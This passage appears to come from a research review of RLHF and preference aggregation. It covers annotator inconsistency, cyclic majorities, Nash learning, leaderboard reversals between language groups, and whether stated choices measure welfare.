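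In the random utility model behind Bradley–Terry, two independent impressions of the same response differ by 0.15 or more with probability

2 · (1 − σ(0.15 · β))

If the ends of the rating scale are treated as utilities of 0 and 1, this gives a β of about 15 for PRISM and 10 for PluriHarms. However, the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, which gives a β of only 6. Across these values of β, the unavoidable distortion ranges from about 3 to 7. These figures are rough too, because people may be more or less consistent when they compare two answers side by side than when they rate one at a time.

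The ratings also suggest that no single β describes the noise well. On pairs of PluriHarms prompts with the same meaning, 29% of scores differed by more than 15 points. A logistic model fitted to that figure predicts that 6% would differ by more than 30 points, but 17% did. People usually gave both prompts similar scores, but when they didn't, the scores were often far apart.

That pattern matters because occasional answers that are random regardless of the responses do not reduce the unavoidable welfare loss. Suppose 40% of answers are coin flips of this kind and the other 60% follow a β of 10. Someone comparing a response worth 1 with a response worth 0 then picks the better one 80% of the time and repeats their choice 68% of the time, as in the memory study. But the coin flips shrink the slopes T and C by the same factor, so the lowest possible distortion is still 5. Low consistency implies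 a smaller unavoidable loss only if it comes from people being less decisive when they care less.

### Noise or disagreement?

Different people often agree, and many of their disagreements involve a tie. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which two people gave the same verdict on about 63% of comparisons, and on about 81% when neither called a tie. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human judges of research ideas gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they gave opposite verdicts just 10% of the time, and most of their disagreements involved a tie.

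We can't compute Saravanan and colleagues' measure of persistent disagreement from these studies. Subtracting the memory study's 32% self-disagreement from Zheng and colleagues' 19% disagreement between people would give a negative variance. The two studies used different people, questions and answer options, so we can't combine their rates.

People judging the same material may differ in consistency as well as opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. Part of the link between consistency and harm ratings could be a ceiling effect, because someone who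 scores everything near 100 has little room to vary. If the link is real, β varies with people's views, and the bounds that assume a shared β no longer hold.

On balance, this evidence best supports the case for richer feedback. At a β of 1.7, RLHF without a KL limit can't do worse than 1.51, so replacing it would gain little. At a β of 10, the choice of method could matter a great deal. The data don't rule out either value. A decisive study would have several hundred people judge the same pairs at least three times, weeks apart, with the option to abstain. It would also measure separately how much each difference matters to them, such as by what they would pay for the better answer. That would show how steep the choice curve is near indifference and where it flattens, and the bound depends on both.

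### How often do majorities cycle?

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that if no pair of responses is tied, some scalar reward agrees with every majority preference exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. Any longer cycle contains a cycle of three responses, so checking triples is enough. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and about 6% of all the ways to divide a population among these rankings produce a cycle.

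With many responses, cycles seem almost certain. Suppose at least three labellers each draw a ranking from the Luce model, which works from the top down, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight λ. If the weights stay within fixed limits, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

This theorem is less damaging to the scalar reward than it sounds. Under the Luce model, a random person ranks y above y' with probability

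λ(y) / (λ(y) + λ(y'))

which is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. The population as a whole therefore has a perfect scalar reward. The cycles appear because a fixed, small number of labellers gives a noisy picture of the population, and with enough responses some triple will come out in a circle by chance. Liu and colleagues state that the constants in their result depend on the number of labellers. The theorem is a warning about small panels of annotators, and it says little about how often real populations have cyclic preferences.

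A cycle also need not affect the policy, because Nash learning without a KL penalty always returns a Condorcet winner if there is one. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, where three form a cycle and the fourth beats them all. They prove that, without ties, Nash learning mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. The useful statistic is therefore how often a prompt has no Condorcet winner, which a count of cycles will overstate.

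Most of the available counts come from Chatbot Arena and concern models rather than responses to one prompt. In one set of its votes, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat each of the other selected models more than half the time, although the votes did not fit a complete ordering of the models. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* examined 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models and found a cyclic component that no scalar score can represent. With about 200 votes per pair, each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so some apparent cycles among evenly matched models could be due to chance.

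Pooling different prompts can also create cycles. For example, suppose three tasks are equally common, and the models rank A, B, C on coding; B, C, A on writing; and C, A, B on translation. A then beats B on two of the three tasks, as B does C and C does A, so the overall majorities form a cycle although no single task has one. This kind of cycle doesn't rule out a scalar reward, because a policy can respond to each prompt differently. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* acknowledges that its votes combine many prompts and annotators, and that the platform chose which models to compare.

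On present evidence, defenders of the scalar reward have the stronger case. The pairwise judge that Ahmed and colleagues used rarely produced cycles, and the human votes examined so far tend to have a clear winner. But no one has run the obvious test, which is to collect ten substantively different answers to each of a few hundred opinion-based prompts and have 400 people judge each of the 45 pairs. This would take 18,000 votes per prompt and give a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points for each pair. The share of prompts without a majority winner, after allowing for chance, would show how often Nash learning and a scalar reward differ on the best response.

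### What a leaderboard may hide

A single Bradley–Terry score per model, as on Chatbot Arena, is easy to read, but a model that beats every other model head-to-head may still not rank first.

It can also hide differences between groups of users. Suppose 70% of votes come from people writing in English, who prefer model A to model B 60% of the time. The other 30% write in other languages and prefer B 65% of the time. A wins 52.5% of all votes and ranks higher, though it is the worse choice for the second group.

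*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* found reversals like this in data from LMArena, a later name for the same platform. The paper grouped votes by prompt language. For the five pairs of models on which the groups differed most, two randomly drawn groups had opposite majorities 42% to 47% of the time. For example, Opus 4 Thinking was stronger overall than Gemini 2.0 Flash, but non-English groups preferred Gemini by a considerable margin.

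A maximal lottery does not fix this, because it gave all its probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro on the pooled votes. The researchers therefore propose a robust lottery, which maximises the worst win rate over many possible mixtures of the groups. With full protection against changes in the mixture, it divided its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. Its win rates were also more stable on new votes, with a gap of about 2% between training and test results, compared with about 6% for the maximal lottery. The groups that had been doing best did modestly worse under the robust lottery.

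*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate equilibrium for each context, such as a task, language or user group. Voters in any one context see only a few of the possible pairs of agents. The paper's method, NashEval, therefore predicts the missing results and then corrects the predictions using the observed votes, with extra weight for pairs that the platform rarely shows. Without this correction, an error in the predicted win rates directly affects the equilibrium. In experiments on simulated and real data, the correction made the learned equilibria more robust.

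These studies support evaluating models by context and group more than they support Nash learning. In the LMArena data, the pooled lottery and an ordinary ranking would both have recommended a single model, and the important differences were between groups. Win rates also do not show how useful a model is. Gölz and colleagues ask whether maximal lotteries or Copeland's rule would identify the most useful models more accurately. Answering that would require a measure of usefulness other than votes.

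### Whose responses do annotators compare?

No one seems to have published a measurement of the gap between the comparison distribution μ and the reference policy π_ref for a current commercial model. Developers rarely describe their comparison data in enough detail for outsiders to estimate this gap.

Public datasets show that the gap can easily arise. Chatbot Arena votes compare models from many companies, so a developer who trains on them learns mostly about other models' answers. In the memory study, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote both answers in each pair, one with access to the user's stored information and one without, so the two answers were linked. From 100 pairs per participant, the researchers kept only the 15 that differed most. This design suited their purpose, but it is far from drawing two responses independently from the model one wants to train.

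Their results show why the source of the answers matters:

| Model that wrote both answers | Preferred the answer using memory | Preferred the answer without memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |

A reward model fitted only to the Gemini comparisons might learn that people dislike personalised answers. A developer who used it to train a model that personalises as well as Claude did would wrongly teach that model to personalise less.

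The gap is hard to measure because the result depends on whether one compares wordings or meanings. Suppose two language models differ by an average of 0.1 nats per token. Over a 500-token answer, the difference is 50 nats, so a typical answer from one model is about 5 × 10²¹ times less likely to come from the other. By that measure, nearly every dataset of other models' answers has an enormous mismatch. But the two models might express the same ideas equally often in different words, in which case the data would still be relevant for a reward model that generalises across wordings.

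The evidence does not yet settle how much the mismatch matters in practice. A laboratory could test this by fitting two reward models to equal numbers of comparisons, one using its own model's responses and the other using responses from several other models. It could then train the same starting model against each reward model and ask a new sample of people how useful the resulting models are. If laboratories also published how often the starting model gives each substantive answer in the comparison data, outsiders could check how far real pipelines are from the worst case.

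### Has anyone measured the welfare loss?

Measuring welfare loss directly requires knowing people's utilities, which is easiest in simulation. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulated 30 users for each of four robots that walk or run. A user's utility for a movement was a weighted average of three scores between 0 and 1, such as stability, energy efficiency and regularity of gait, with different weights for each user. Every user labelled 50 or 100 short clips as good or bad.

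The researchers compared three ways of using these labels. The first pooled all the labels to learn a single reward and trained one policy. The second trained a separate reward and policy for each user. The third, their own method, PREC, sorted users into two, three or five groups while learning a reward for each. They then computed average welfare, the average for the worst-off 30% of users, and the geometric mean of utilities, which is a form of the Nash product.

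With three or five groups, PREC outperformed the pooled policy on all three measures for all four robots. Individual policies also did worse than PREC, because 50 or 100 labels were too few to learn one person's tastes reliably. These patterns largely persisted when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels. Averaged over the three group counts, PREC's average welfare ranged from 0.47 to 0.80 across the robots, and the average for the worst-off users ranged from 0.17 to 0.59.

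Estimating the groups well can matter as much as having groups at all. PREC first learns general features of movement from everyone's clips, and it draws a little on other groups' labels when learning each group's preferences. Removing these two steps lowered average utility for the worst-off users of one robot from 0.48 to 0.19.

The result supports using more than one policy, but it doesn't show how much of the pooled policy's shortfall comes from combining preferences badly. Even the best possible single policy would give some users movements they dislike. To separate the two losses, Kim and colleagues would need to also train a single policy directly on the users' true average utility. They used good-or-bad labels, which contain some information about absolute quality that pairwise comparisons lack, and they did not test Nash learning.

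Studies with real people have so far been narrower. Neither the coffee study by Brodkey and colleagues nor the estimates by Wojtowicz and colleagues involved trained language models. The losses in the simulated shop came from misleading early ratings, not from disagreement between customers.

Automatic judges can't replace users' own judgements. In the memory study, a language model with access to a user's stored information predicted which answer the user preferred only 59.6% of the time, and existing reward models averaged 58.8%. Always guessing the more common choice would have scored about as well, and both kinds of judge chose personalised answers much more often than users did. A reward model trained on users' own judgements reached 72.8% on the pairs where one answer was "much better", which is respectable because the repeat test suggests that even perfect knowledge of people's underlying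 preferences would predict only about 85% of such choices.

The evidence shows that welfare losses can occur, but their typical size in language models remains unknown. A good experiment would train several policies from the same comparisons and the same starting model, using RLHF, Nash learning and separate rewards for groups. It would randomly assign users to the policies for several weeks and measure outcomes such as whether users completed their tasks and whether they still endorsed the advice later. It would also need to assign some users to the starting model, to show whether preference training left people worse off.

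### Do stated choices measure welfare?

Any such experiment also needs a defensible measure of benefit. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions to argue that researchers should ask whether annotators have preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Other experiments found that people can choose A over B but rate B higher.

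They divide annotators' answers into four kinds:

- **Non-attitudes:** the person has no view but answers because someone asked.
- **Constructed preferences:** the person forms a view on the spot, and it depends on what happens to seem relevant.
- **Measurement artefacts:** the person misread the task or the question failed in some other way.
- **Genuine preferences:** the person has a real view, which may still be somewhat unsettled.

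PRISM contains 44 cases in which someone scored exactly the same exchange twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points. Of these, 25 (57%) were classified as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. These proportions describe only answers already known to be inconsistent, so the share of non-attitudes among all annotations may not be 57%.

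Non-attitudes may do less harm than the paper implies. Someone who doesn't care which greeting they get loses nothing if the model picks the wrong one, and if their choices are random, they only push the win rate towards one half. Non-attitudes are more harmful when people without a view lean the same way. Suppose 60% of annotators have no opinion but pick the longer answer 70% of the time, while the other 40% do care and pick the shorter answer 70% of the time. The longer answer wins 54% of comparisons, even though the annotators who care usually prefer the shorter one. Neither Nash learning nor a better loss function would correct this.

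Checking each annotator's consistency won't reveal whether annotators interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could answer with perfect consistency, and the developer would mistake three readings of the question for three sets of values. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that even qualified human evaluators often contradicted themselves, or preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, when comparing complex, high-quality answers.

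Some critics reject preferences as the target even when people hold them firmly. RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* cites Amartya Sen's point that a choice is not a preference, and Albert Hirschman's that people have preferences about their own preferences, as when someone wishes they didn't want to smoke. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to treating preferences as the basis of value. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that even coherent preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025) proposes aligning models with explicit axioms, arguing that people are better at stating rational principles than at following them. It cites PRISM's finding that the preferences people show in conversations with models differ from those they stated in an earlier survey.

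One reply is that developers need some proxy for what is good for people. Choosing axioms or aspirations, interpreting them in particular cases and checking the results also require human judgements that may be unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues do not want to abandon RLHF. They accept that many comparisons, especially those with a clear difference in quality, probably reflect stable preferences, and that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning from. They also argue that better noise models would not solve the problem. Such models can estimate how erratic an annotator is, but answers that reflect no preference need different treatment from answers that reflect a view held under a particular wording.

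Their evidence strengthens the case for collecting richer feedback and weakens any argument that treats average welfare as known when it is inferred from single clicks. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent answers makes a better model. One way to find out would be to collect several measures from the same people: an immediate choice, a repeated choice with the answers reworded, an option to express no preference, and a judgement after they have seen the consequences. The measure that best predicted how people's tasks turned out, and what they still endorsed months later, would be the best candidate to stand in for welfare in training.
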